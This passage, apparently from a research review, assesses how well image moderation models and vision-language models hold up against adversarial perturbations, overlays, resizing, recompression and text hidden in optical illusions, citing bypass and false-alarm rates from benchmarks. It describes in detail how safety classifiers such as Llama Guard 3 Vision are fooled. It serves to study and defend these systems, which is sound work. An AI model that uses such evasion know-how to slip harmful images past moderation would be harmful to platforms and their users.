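The conventional classifiers' average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.51, and the VLMs' from 0.56 to 0.73. Qu and colleagues conclude that VLMs are more resilient, and that building on a large pre-trained model works better than training a small one from scratch.

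The averages understate the gap under attack because they include random noise, which almost all conventional classifiers withstood. Without noise, the conventional classifiers average 0.07 to 0.34 on real-world images, against 0.42 for InstructBLIP and 0.65 for LLaVA. Most of this gap comes from PGD, which reduced every conventional classifier's score to practically zero. Results were mixed under the other two attacks, and MultiHeaded did better than InstructBLIP against both on real-world images.

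Only the noise column is relevant to simple transformations, and in it the conventional classifiers did as well as the VLMs or slightly better. LLaVA lost about 5% of its correct answers, though some of that loss may be random variation in its replies. But a change of 1% is less than three steps on a scale of 256, and few people would notice it. We therefore can't use this test to predict how either kind of model would perform on the visible grain in the 2026 audit, let alone on inverted colours.

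The attacks on the VLMs may also have been weaker. A conventional classifier returns a score that an attacker can optimize against directly. A VLM returns text, so the researchers pushed it towards a chosen answer, such as "unsafe", and used a separate language model to check whether the verdict had changed. This target is less direct, and they allowed the same number of steps for a much larger model. LLaVA takes its image features from CLIP, as four of the conventional classifiers do. If robustness depended only on those features, PGD should have hurt LLaVA about as much as it hurt those four. Either the language model on top adds real stability or the attack on LLaVA was weaker, and these results don't show which.

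Fine-tuning raised the VLM's scores much further. PerspectiveVision, a moderator made by training LLaVA on most of the UnsafeBench images, had an average robust accuracy of 0.952 on the remaining images and 0.912 on a separate set of AI-generated ones. Against PGD alone, it scored 0.926 and 0.886. These scores are remarkably high for a model that wasn't trained on attacked images, and later results for similar moderators give reason to doubt them.

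### Open moderation models since 2024

Several companies and research groups have fine-tuned VLMs for moderation and released them for anyone to download. The best documented is Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, which checks conversations that include an image. Meta's paper, *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), reports a PGD attack on 100 harmful conversations. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which restates Meta's results, a faint perturbation raised the share of harmful content misclassified from 21% to 70%.

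The model did much better at judging a chatbot's replies. Even with no limit on how much the image could change, it passed only 27% of unsafe replies, up from 6% without an attack. This is probably because the harm is in the text of the reply, which the attack didn't change. A platform that checks uploaded pictures has no reply to read, so the 70% figure is more relevant to it.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, tried to make moderators flag harmless images rather than miss harmful ones. They tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, two LlavaGuard models and ShieldVLM on everyday images that the models almost never flagged unedited. Their optimised perturbations caused false alarms in 70% to 86% of cases even when they did not know what text a user would send with the image. The rate was above 90% with text they had used to prepare the perturbation.

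LlavaGuard, like PerspectiveVision, is a VLM that its developers fine-tuned on human-labelled unsafe images. The attack on LlavaGuard allowed larger pixel changes and many more steps than UnsafeBench did. It also counted only errors in one direction, while robust accuracy in UnsafeBench covers both safe and unsafe images. The results therefore don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that fine-tuning a VLM for moderation gives much less protection than 0.952 implies once an attacker has the model and puts in more effort.

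These attacks rarely transfer between models. Shi and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one moderator fooled another in fewer than 4% of cases, which they attributed to the models' different vision encoders. That is reassuring for a closed service such as omni-moderation, but it doesn't protect against ordinary edits.

No published test appears to measure how LlavaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma 2 or Llama Guard 4 hold up under ordinary edits. Alecci and colleagues name the first two as targets for future work. Llama Guard 4 is Meta's successor to both the vision model and its text-only counterpart, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes it as a 12-billion-parameter model cut down from Llama 4 Scout. A newer base model does not guarantee good performance on images. *ProGuard* (2025) compared models on unedited inputs and found that the Llama Guard models were notably worse at naming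 the type of harm when the input included an image than when it was text alone.

Tests of general-purpose VLMs give some idea of how robust moderators built on them might be. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes these models as fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because their huge training sets contain plenty of damaged pictures, though noise, blur and snow affected them more. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tested models on difficult exam questions about images, Google's Gemma 3, the model family behind ShieldGemma 2, lost up to 9.9 percentage points of accuracy. Larger models were not clearly more robust. Under a strong zoom blur, the versions of InternVL3.5 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost 11.1, 12.3 and 9.6 points. Answering an exam question takes more visual detail than recognising nudity, so the same blur might affect moderation less.

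### What a fair comparison would need

Alecci and colleagues set out to learn whether the shift to foundation models has made image moderation more robust, but their audit cannot answer that because Amazon and Google do not disclose what kind of model they use. The results of Google's SafeSearch on pornography, for example, would favour whichever design it runs on, a conventional classifier or a foundation model. The audit does establish that simple edits can bypass a service built on a foundation model. This supports the researchers' more modest conclusion that switching to such a service does not by itself provide a reliable barrier.

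A like-for-like test would need models whose design is public. NudeNet, Q16, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 can all be downloaded, so someone could run them on the same images, under one written policy, with the same edits at the same strengths. The images should be ones that every model classifies correctly before editing. UnsafeBench drew a separate sample for each classifier, so it did not test NudeNet and LLaVA on the same set of images.

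Lowering any classifier's threshold reduces bypasses but makes it flag more harmless images. A fair test would therefore set each model's threshold to give the same false positive rate on unedited images, say 5%, and then compare bypass rates. For a VLM that answers in words, the tester can use the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" as its score.

Even then, a difference between NudeNet and LlavaGuard could come from the training images, the vision encoder or the language model. A tester could train a simple classifier head and a VLM on the same labelled images with the same encoder to see whether the language model, the expensive part of the new design, adds any robustness.

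The closest thing to such a test comes from a related task, deciding whether a photograph is private. In *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025) compared three open vision-language models (VLMs) with purpose-built privacy classifiers on two public datasets, and tested robustness to compression, lighting changes and random noise. The VLMs were robust to these edits but less accurate than a small specialised network with about 24 million parameters. On the larger dataset, that network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on private and on public images) was 80%, compared with 71% for LLaVA, the best of the three VLMs. The specialised network also took only about 9 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics card, while LLaVA took half a second on a far more powerful one.

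The VLMs may be stable partly because they are biased. A model that strongly favours one answer will tend to repeat it after an edit, whether or not it is correct. On the smaller dataset, LLaVA flagged 89% of the private images, but only 41% of the images it flagged were private. Another VLM, Phi-3.5-Vision, had the opposite bias and missed more than half of the private images in both datasets.

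## What do overlays, resizing and recompression do to a classifier?

Nobody appears to have published bypass rates for overlays, resizing or recompression on a current commercial moderation service. The seven edits in the July 2026 audit were all noise, blur or colour changes, and Alecci and colleagues call the robustness of commercial image moderation "comparatively underexplored". Nearly all the evidence on these three edits comes from related tasks, such as naming the animal in a photograph, answering multiple-choice questions about a picture or deciding whether a photograph is private. This evidence can show which edits disturb image models and suggest why, but a platform can't use it to estimate how many pornographic pictures OpenAI's, Amazon's or Google's service would miss.

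### Overlays and composites

An opaque sticker or caption replaces the pixels beneath it and leaves the rest of the picture alone. A translucent overlay changes every pixel it covers. Image software computes it as a weighted sum of two pictures:

$$z_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,o_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a pixel value in the original picture, $o_i$ is the value at the same place in the overlay, and $\alpha$ is the overlay's opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). To make a composite, someone instead shrinks the picture and places it on or inside another one, for instance on the screen of a phone in a photo.

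Blending an overlay into a picture weakens the picture's own contrast and adds new edges. Suppose an arm has a pixel value of 200 and the wall behind it has a value of 100, so the arm's outline is a step of 100. An overlay with an opacity of 0.3 reduces that step to 70. If the overlay consists of black and white lines, each line adds a step of 0.3 × 255, or about 77, which is slightly stronger than the arm's outline.

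A person looking at the result usually sees two layers, a picture and something in front of it. The model receives only the sums. The first step in most vision encoders is linear, which means that it multiplies pixel values by learned weights and adds up the results, often in a way that responds to an edge at a certain angle. For a set of weights $w$,

$$w\cdot z = (1-\alpha)\,(w\cdot x) + \alpha\,(w\cdot o)$$

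Blending an overlay into a picture makes every first-layer feature a mixture of the picture's feature and the overlay's, in the same proportions as the pixels, and nothing marks which part came from which image. Later layers may separate the two. Any mixture that remains may change the decision, depending on what the model has learned to detect and how close the picture's score was to the threshold. In the 2019 tests of commercial labelling services, blending changed the top label of almost every cat picture.

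#### Google's obfuscation benchmark

Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) describe a better-designed test in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. Working in Google's research groups and its advertising-safety team, they built a public set of edited images, with edits modelled on ones they had seen people use against Google's own policy classifiers. They count an edit as an obfuscation even if it is obvious, as long as a viewer can still tell what the picture shows.

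Five of the 22 edits are overlays, including grids of icons, repeated text and a second photograph, and four are composites. The others warp or rotate the picture, change its colours in blocks or stripes, or use a neural network to redraw it in the style of a painting or texture. One edit adds patches that earlier researchers had optimised to fool classifiers, so not all the edits are simple.

The pictures are harmless photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 fine-grained classes, including more than 100 dog breeds. People can't be expected to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier through a grid of icons, so Stimberg and colleagues grouped 207 of the classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, chair and clock. They also chose overlay photographs that showed nothing from those 16 classes, so each blended picture has only one right answer, unlike those in the 2019 cat test.

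The researchers set the strength of each edit by searching for the settings that most harmed the performance of one large image classifier. They then looked at 50 examples and switched to milder settings if more than two were unrecognisable. The 2026 audit has no such human check, but 50 images is a small sample. Two unrecognisable images in 50 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to nearly 14%. Because the search used feedback from one classifier, the edits were tuned against it and its close relatives but not against the other models.

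Stimberg and colleagues kept three of the edits out of the set on which developers may train: a coloured pattern over the picture, triangular areas of reduced contrast, and a composite that places the picture at an angle inside a photographed scene. The main score uses only these three. To imitate an uploader who tries several edits and needs only one to work, it counts a picture as correct only if the model names the right class under all three:

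$$A = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{c=1}^{16}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x\in c} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T_1(x)) = f(T_2(x)) = f(T_3(x)) = c\big]$$

Here $T_1$ to $T_3$ are the edits, $n_c$ is the number of pictures in class $c$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each class has equal weight so that dogs don't dominate the score. Without this weighting, a model that recognised only dogs would score almost 53%. Under the worst-case rule, a model that is right 80% of the time under each edit can score anything from 40%, if its mistakes under each edit fall on different pictures, to 80%, if they all fall on the same ones.

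#### Results for pretrained models

The researchers ran 38 existing models on the benchmark without training them on any of the edits. The best was ViT-B8, a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small square patches and processes them together. It scored about 62%, so an uploader with three edits to choose from would have fooled it on almost four pictures in ten.

Within each family of models, larger versions did better, and models that were more accurate on unedited photographs also tended to be more robust. The two newer families, vision transformers and ConvNeXt, beat the older ones, but they had also trained on a larger collection of images, so their advantage can't be attributed to design alone. One older family allows a cleaner comparison, because its developers released the same networks trained with and without the larger collection. The extra data improved accuracy on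 all 22 edits. In a similar comparison for ConvNeXt, the extra data helped less consistently, with no improvement on icon overlays or on two of the three held-out edits.

CLIP is the most relevant of the 38 models, since several of the moderation classifiers in UnsafeBench use its features. The researchers used it without ImageNet training, by comparing each picture with captions that name the classes. It did slightly worse than a conventionally trained model with the same kind of encoder under the coloured pattern and the reduced contrast, but better on the angled composite. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data already contained pictures like the composite, which seems likely, as people post photographs of screens and posters. If so, the edits that a moderation classifier handles badly may depend on which ones were common in its training data, and a good result on one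 overlay would be little evidence of a good result on another.

No single model did best on all 22 edits. The largest ConvNeXt beat the best vision transformer on 8 of them, including by nearly 9 percentage points when the picture was placed inside another photograph.

To estimate how much of the remaining 38% was due to model error and how much to unreadable pictures, the researchers counted a prediction as correct if at least one of several models got it right. The score rose to 80% with ViT-B8 and the best CLIP model together, and to 87% with the best model from each of five families. It reached 95% with all 38 models, but the researchers give little weight to that figure because lucky guesses accumulate as models are added. They conclude that a single model could realistically score above 80%. If so, at least 18% of the pictures contained enough information to classify, but ViT-B8 still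 got them wrong.

For every family except CLIP, the three held-out edits gave scores among the lowest of the 1,540 possible sets of three, so a less determined uploader would do worse than 38%.

The scoring rule is also more lenient than a moderation threshold in one way and stricter in another. A model passes as long as the right class outscores the other 15, even if its confidence has collapsed, whereas a moderation service would stop flagging the picture once the score fell below the threshold. But the score for a broad class is the average over its members, so the dog class, with 109 breeds, can never score more than 0.92%. A model that gives almost all its probability to "husky" but 1% to "airplane", a class with a single member, gets the picture wrong. Overlays that shift a little probability to other classes will therefore seem more damaging for dogs, and for birds (49 members), than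 they really are. The effect on the total is limited because these are two classes of 16.

The order of resizing and editing matters more for moderation. The researchers cropped and shrank each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before adding the edit, so the edit reached the model at full sharpness. When someone uploads an edited phone photograph thousands of pixels wide, the service shrinks the picture and overlay together. This may blur a fine pattern into a faint tint but leave a coarse one visible.

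All these models are now old, and there seem to be no published benchmark results for current VLMs. Anyone can test newer models, because the researchers released the edited images. They withheld the editing code to avoid giving people a tool for evading moderation. They also trained models on 19 of the edits, which helped far more with those 19 than with the three they held out.

For VLMs, the nearest substitute is *VLM-RobustBench*, which includes a text overlay and a watermark among its 49 edits. Besides the exam questions, it uses MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend much more on seeing the picture. Removing the picture lowered the models' scores by an average of 47 percentage points on MMBench, compared with 12 on the exam questions. At the strongest setting on MMBench, neither the text overlay nor the watermark was among the five most harmful edits for any of the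 nine models in the main comparison. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the best of the nine, this means that each lowered the score by less than about 6 points. A solid block over the middle of the picture did more harm to some models, as expected, since it removes content. At the mildest setting, where most edits do almost nothing, the text overlay was among the five most harmful edits for Gemma 3, and the watermark was for Qwen3-VL-30B, but they lowered scores by only 2.3 and 1.1 points.

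These overlays are milder than Google's, and a multiple-choice question gives the model a hint about what to look for. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary watermark or caption doesn't confuse a modern VLM much. The words in a caption can also cause problems that have little to do with blending.

### Resizing

Most uploads are resized at least twice. A phone or messaging app shrinks the photograph to save data, and the moderation software shrinks it again to fit the model. The model therefore judges the picture at a different size from the one people see.

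Software shrinks a picture by computing each new pixel from the old ones, which is called resampling. Good software averages all the old pixels in the area the new one covers, while crude software picks one and skips the rest. If a picture consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, averaging pairs of pixels turns it an even grey, but picking every second pixel turns it entirely black or entirely white. With slightly different spacing, the second method produces broad stripes that were never in the picture. This false pattern is called aliasing, and it also appears in photographs of striped shirts.

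Shrinking an image by a factor $s$ can preserve only patterns that repeat at intervals of at least $2s$ pixels. Finer patterns disappear if the software averages neighboring pixels, or turn into aliasing if it doesn't. Two programs can therefore produce visibly different small copies of the same photograph, and a model can classify them differently even though nobody has edited the photograph.

#### What is left of a small detail

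Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and contains a detail 100 pixels across, such as a small wound or a symbol on a sleeve. On a large screen a person can see it without trouble. If the software shrinks the photograph to a width of 448 pixels, the detail becomes

$$100 \times \frac{448}{4000} = 11.2 \text{ pixels}$$

across. Many vision transformers divide the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and start by condensing each patch into one list of numbers. The detail is smaller than a single patch. If it happens to lie across a corner where four patches meet, each of them gets only a few pixels of it, mixed with background. At a width of 224 pixels, the detail would be less than 6 pixels across.

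A person shown the shrunken copy might not recognise the detail either, so it matters which copy the human judges see in a test. If they see only the full-size upload, a "safe" decision looks like poor judgement by the classifier, even though resizing had removed the evidence before the classifier ran. The failure is just as serious for the platform, but a better classifier would not fix it if the resizing step stayed the same.

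If a model takes square images, the software must squash a wide photograph, crop its sides or pad it with blank strips. Cropping can remove the harmful part of the image.

Shrinking an image also weakens its noise. Averaging $n$ pixels reduces independent random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a picture shrunk to a quarter of its width, with each new pixel averaging 16 old ones, keeps a quarter of the noise. The same noise is therefore a much weaker edit on a large photograph than on a small one, and a test that reports the noise setting but not the picture size is hard to interpret.

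#### Fixed and variable input sizes

Older encoders shrink every picture to one fixed size. Many recent VLMs use dynamic resolution, which keeps more pixels for larger pictures by cutting them into tiles or using a larger grid of patches. This should help with small details. In its discussion of blur, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that fixed-size encoders lose fine detail more readily.

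With dynamic resolution, a small change in image size can abruptly change the number of tiles or patches. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects a model's answers, using pairs of pictures that differed by one pixel in height or width. In some pairs, the extra pixel made the model's software switch to a different layout of tiles or patches; in nearby control pairs, it did not. Across seven models and four sets of questions, models answered correctly for one picture and wrongly for the other 5.6 percentage points more often when the layout changed.

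No one can see a one-pixel difference in size, so neither picture is harder in any ordinary sense. To separate the effect of the layout from that of the pixels, Lin and colleagues also gave four of the models the same picture under both layouts. Changing only the layout flipped more answers than changing only the pixels, by 3.6 to 7.9 points.

The study examined 300 errors, and in 59% of them the model could read the correct answer from the picture when told what to read. It had received the detail but failed to use it when answering the original question. This could be a problem for VLM moderators, because "is this image unsafe?" gives the model very little guidance on where to look. But the study's questions were about reading text and charts, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a moderation prompt. Labels can also flip in either direction, and a one-pixel change is unlikely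 to flip the label of a picture that a service flags with high confidence.

#### Measured losses

The table gives the average accuracy loss on MMBench, in percentage points, for the four families of VLMs in *VLM-RobustBench* at the strongest setting of each edit. Without edits, the models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly. Shot noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. A dash means the paper gives no family average.

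| Model family | Enlarging | Shrinking | Pixelation | Shot noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 28.7 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 30.6 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo2 | 33.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 5.6 | – |
| Gemma 3 | 32.1 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 12.9 | – |

The paper's claim that VLMs are "spatially fragile" is based on the large losses caused by enlarging pictures. The researchers hypothesize that resampling leaves traces which disturb the patches the encoder was trained on, but there are reasons to doubt that this explains the largest losses. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, and Gemma 3 normally scales every picture to one fixed size, so an enlarged copy should reach the encoder looking much like the original. Yet the model lost 32 points on enlarged pictures and only 9 on shrunken ones, even though shrinking destroys detail.

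A simpler explanation is that the test may have enlarged each picture and then cropped it, removing things the models were asked about. The paper lists a scale factor for this edit but doesn't specify whether the pictures were also cropped. Until someone checks, it would be unwise to quote the 26 to 34 points that individual models lost as the effect of enlarging an image. The moderate losses from shrinking are easier to accept.

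Two of the paper's other results fit the commercial audit fairly well. Colour inversion lowered the nine models' scores by 10.1 points on average, while greyscale and a channel swap each lowered them by 3.2. Inversion was also the most damaging of these three edits for every service and dataset that Alecci and colleagues tested. This is some reason to think question-answering tests can help rank edits, even if they can't predict bypass rates. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and mirroring them lowered scores by 6.9, but both edits can change the right answer to a question about left, right, above or below, so these drops may overstate the problem for moderation.

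### Recompression

Most photographs online are JPEG files, and many apps compress them again each time someone forwards them. JPEG saves space by discarding differences that people rarely notice. It separates brightness from colour, then by default averages the colour values over each two-by-two block of pixels (*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, 2026). Brightness keeps its full resolution.

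Next, the encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It stores how much of each pattern the block contains, but only in coarse steps. If $F$ is the amount of one pattern and $q$ is the step size for that pattern, the decoder gets back

$$\hat F = q \cdot \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{F}{q}\right)$$

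This rounding, called quantisation, causes most of the information loss. With a step of 10, an amount of 37 becomes 40, which is barely visible, but an amount of 4 becomes 0, which removes that pattern from the block. Fine patterns usually have larger steps than coarse ones, so they disappear first. A lower quality setting makes all the steps larger. Because the encoder rounds each block separately, neighbouring blocks may no longer match at their borders, which produces the small squares seen in heavily compressed pictures.

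On the usual quality scale, which runs up to 100, *RECAP* (2026) describes compression at 70 as nearly imperceptible, at 30 as subtle and at 10 as clearly blocky. How much of the blockiness reaches the model depends on the image's size. When software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 448, each 8-pixel compression block becomes less than one pixel wide, so the block borders largely average out. The borders remain intact in a picture small enough that the software doesn't need to shrink it.

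#### Why JPEG is a mild edit for most models

At the strongest compression in VLM-RobustBench, a quality of 20, MMBench scores fell by 0.3 percentage points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models, which is only a few questions out of 869. Noise, pixelation and shrinking each lowered the same models' scores by many times as much.

The net loss in accuracy can understate how many correct answers turned wrong, because some wrong answers also become right. The bypass rate counts only the correct answers that turned wrong, so it is a better guide to moderation. It was between 0.8% and 2.3% for eight of the nine models and 4.3% for Gemma 3. Error rates of that size would be noticeable on a platform with millions of uploads, but colour inversion had a much larger effect in the audit.

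The likeliest reason is that image models learn from pictures collected online, which are mostly JPEGs to begin with.

There are exceptions. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared nine models on the same pictures saved at several JPEG qualities, none below 70. On a test of depth perception, the models' ranking changed considerably with JPEG quality, and even Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places. On a more conventional test of knowledge about pictures, only one pair of models swapped. Rankings exaggerate such effects, because a handful of answers can reorder models with similar scores. But the result shows that invisible compression can change decisions that were already close, and a moderation service makes many such decisions near its threshold.

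*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* found a much larger effect, but on images that no ordinary user would upload, with pixels trained to improve a model's performance. Resizing these images lowered accuracy by 21 to 39 points, depending on the model. JPEG compression also did serious damage, but was harmless without the colour averaging step. Information that an optimiser has hidden in fine colour detail is more fragile than the content of a photograph. Some optimised perturbations may be fragile for the same reason, which is why people have proposed recompression as a defence.

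#### Private photographs

Baia and colleagues' study of privacy classification is closer to moderation than the question-answering tests are, because the model makes one yes-or-no decision about a whole picture. They tested LLaVA, Phi-3.5-Vision and the small specialised network on 1,796 photographs, a quarter of them private, with JPEG qualities from 100 down to 25, changes in brightness and two kinds of noise. All three classifiers held up well under JPEG compression. Noise did more harm, but the effect depended on its type. LLaVA withstood Gaussian noise but lost accuracy under salt noise, which adds only white specks. The difference may come from the averaging that happens when the software shrinks the picture. Gaussian noise brightens some pixels and darkens others, so its changes partly cancel, whereas white specks leave a pale haze.

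When LLaVA changed its decision, it usually switched from "public" to "private", and photographs that it had correctly called private mostly stayed private. In moderation, this pattern would cause more false alarms and few bypasses. But LLaVA is biased towards "private", and a model with the opposite bias might produce bypasses instead.

Phi-3.5-Vision gave no clear yes or no for 127 of the unedited photographs (7%) and for 601 (33%) under the strongest Gaussian noise. JPEG compression caused no such increase. The researchers counted every unclear answer as "private", so the drop in measured accuracy understates how much the model's answers worsened. A moderation system that treated unclear answers as "safe" would have let all 601 photographs through.

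## Why do moderation models miss text that people can read?

Sometimes the only harmful part of a picture is its caption or overlaid text. To catch such a picture, a VLM has to read the words and then judge what they mean in context. "Drink a glass every morning" is ordinary advice on a carton of orange juice and dangerous on a bottle of bleach. If the model doesn't read the words, it judges only the harmless scene and answers "safe". It gives the same answer if it reads the words but doesn't recognize the danger, so the platform can't tell from the verdict alone which step failed.

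Suppose a model reads the text in a share $r$ of harmful images and judges a share $j$ of those images harmful. It may also flag a share $g$ of the images whose text it didn't read, perhaps because of their style. The share it catches is then

$$\text{caught} = r\,j + (1-r)\,g$$

If a model can read 40% of harmful texts, recognises half of those as harmful and never flags text it can't read, it catches 20% of the total. Perfect judgement would raise that to 40%. Catching more would require better reading or flagging images by their appearance alone.

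### SmuggleBench

In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two steps separately. Their benchmark, SmuggleBench, has 1,700 images with disguised harmful text, about two-thirds collected online and the rest generated. In 1,400 images, the words are hard for a model to read, such as when they are tiny, handwritten or part of an optical illusion. In the other 300, the words are legible, but their surroundings hide what they mean.

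Three people checked each image, and the researchers kept it only if at least two of them read the same text in it. Still, one of the three may have failed to read some of the images that were kept, and a paid annotator probably looks more carefully than someone scrolling past.

The first measure is the share of images that a model calls safe. Li and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but it differs from the bypass rate because there is no unedited image that the model flagged first. The second, rather crude measure is the share of harmful texts that the model transcribes. A text counts as transcribed if all its characters appear anywhere in the answer, in any order, so "milk" would count as a transcription of "kill". But a single wrong character makes the whole text count as missed.

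The prompt told each model to transcribe the text before judging it. Each cell gives the percentage called safe, then the percentage transcribed.

| Model | Hard to read | Legible but disguised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5 / 9.9 | 98.7 / 45.1 | 98.6 / 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 / 22.6 | 83.7 / 64.2 | 84.5 / 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 93.1 / 15.5 | 89.7 / 58.2 | 91.9 / 29.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 90.1 / 17.2 | 83.0 / 59.2 | 87.7 / 31.2 |
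| Qwen3-VL 32B | 89.7 / 14.7 | 91.3 / 57.9 | 90.2 / 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 90.4 / 16.8 | 90.3 / 59.9 | 90.4 / 31.1 |

The overall figures give equal weight to each of the nine kinds of disguise, although the number of images per kind ranges from 100 to 400. Weighting every image equally instead barely changes the share of images that GPT-5 called safe, but it lowers the share that GPT-5 transcribed from 21.6% to about 15%. The share that Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed falls from 36.5% to about 28%.

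Model size made little difference. The share of images labeled safe varied by about 4 percentage points across the four Qwen models, and the largest did worse than the 30B model.

#### Unread text and misjudged text

The models' failure to read text is clearest with the optical illusions. GPT-5 transcribed 0.3% of the hidden texts and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.8%, and both classified about 99% of these images as safe. Handwriting was the easiest of the nine kinds of image for Gemini, which transcribed 44% of the handwritten texts and flagged 39% of the images. Gemini also transcribed 40% of the tiny texts, and some of the rest may have vanished when software shrank the picture.

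The legible group shows the other failure, in which a model reads the text but does not flag it. GPT-5 transcribed 45.1% of these texts but flagged only 1.3% of the images. Even if it had transcribed the text in every image it flagged, it flagged fewer than 3% of the images whose text it transcribed. For Gemini, the same calculation gives at most about 25%.

Li and colleagues attribute the misses in the first group to models failing to read the text. That is mostly right, but GPT-5 also failed to flag much of the text it could read. It transcribed 9.9% of the texts and flagged 1.5% of the images, so it let through at least 85% of what it had transcribed. At that rate, it would have missed most of the images even if it had read every word correctly.

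One possible reason is that GPT-5's standard for what counts as harmful differs from the researchers'. The main results don't show how often each model flags the same words in plain type, so it's hard to say how much of the 98.6% is due to the disguise.

### Hateful messages in optical illusions

An earlier study, *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested models on 62 slurs, slogans and hate symbols, first shown plainly and then as illusions in 1,571 generated scenes, each containing one message. The table lists the percentages flagged by some of the fifteen systems.

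| System | Words, plain | Words, hidden | Symbols, plain | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft multimodal service | 21.7 | 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.2 |
| Q16 | 69.6 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 3.0 | 89.7 | 4.3 |

The disguise clearly caused the two VLMs to miss the messages. GPT-4o flagged 100% of the plain messages partly because the researchers had used it to confirm that they were hateful, but Gemini 2 had nearly the same drop in detection. Omni-moderation and SafeSearch flagged few messages even in plain form, as expected, since neither has a hate category for images. Their low scores on the illusions are therefore very weak evidence about whether they can read the disguised text.

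Human annotators noticed the hidden message at once in 1,031 of the 1,571 images, but in the other 540 they found it only after the researchers blurred or shrank the picture. The models did badly even on the images where people saw the message at once. In those, GPT-4o flagged 5.3% of the hidden words and 4.0% of the symbols.

Reluctance to mention hate doesn't fully explain the models' failures, because on 260 similar illusions containing a harmless digit, no VLM named the digit more than 10% of the time. When Qu and colleagues blurred the hateful illusions and then evened out their contrast, the share GPT-4o flagged rose from 3% to 70%, and the share Q16 flagged rose from 21% to 82%. Both could judge many of the messages once they were easier to read. Omni-moderation still flagged only 2%.

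A filter that makes hateful illusions easier to catch may also cause false alarms on harmless ones. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, tested this by adding harmless digit illusions to the same dataset. Fixed filters reached a balanced accuracy of at most about 60%, where guessing gives 50%, while their system reached 93.2%. It compares several altered versions of each picture with a library of known slurs and symbols, and it learns which versions to rely on for each picture. Someone has to keep the library up to date, but adding an entry doesn't require retraining the detector.

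### Step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tried two remedies on SmuggleBench and checked both for false alarms on harmless images from the web. One was step-by-step prompting, which instructs the model to inspect the image closely and then consider the meaning of any text before classifying the image. For the largest Qwen3-VL model, this lowered the share of harmful images classified as safe from 90.4% to 83.2%, but raised the false positive rate from 1.5% to 4.2%.

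Whether the new prompt is worth using depends on how common disguised text is. If one upload in a thousand contained harmful disguised text and the rest were harmless, the new prompt would catch 72 more harmful pictures per million uploads and wrongly flag about 27,000 more harmless ones.

The prompt didn't help with illusions either. The model called 99% of them safe both before and after. Step-by-step instructions had also done little in the 2025 study, because longer reasoning can't do much with a message the model hasn't read. For hidden words, the instructions lowered the detection rate of eight of the nine VLMs, though most of the changes were tiny because the rates were already so low. The exception was LLaVA-Next, whose rate rose from 0.5% to 10.2%.

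Fine-tuning helped a model flag harmful images much more than it helped the model read the text in them. The researchers trained an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half of the SmuggleBench images and an equal number of harmless ones, then tested it on the other halves. The share of harmful images it called safe fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, but the share of texts it transcribed rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%.

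These numbers imply that the model mostly wasn't reading the messages. It caught 86.5% of the images. Even if it flagged every image whose text it transcribed, it must also have flagged at least 79% of the images whose text it didn't transcribe ($g$ in the formula above). The researchers infer that it learned to recognize the look of disguised text, and I see no better explanation.

The false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 8.2%, and testing on ordinary web pictures may understate the problem. If the model flags a style rather than the words, it would probably flag harmless handwriting, decorative lettering and illusion art more often. A better control would disguise harmless words in the same ways.

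### Legible claims on shopping sites

Sellers who break advertising rules often make the banned claim indirectly, in readable text. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,961 product images and 2,833 product texts from Chinese shopping platforms, covering goods such as slimming aids and health supplements. Specialists in advertising law labelled each item with the rules it broke, if any.

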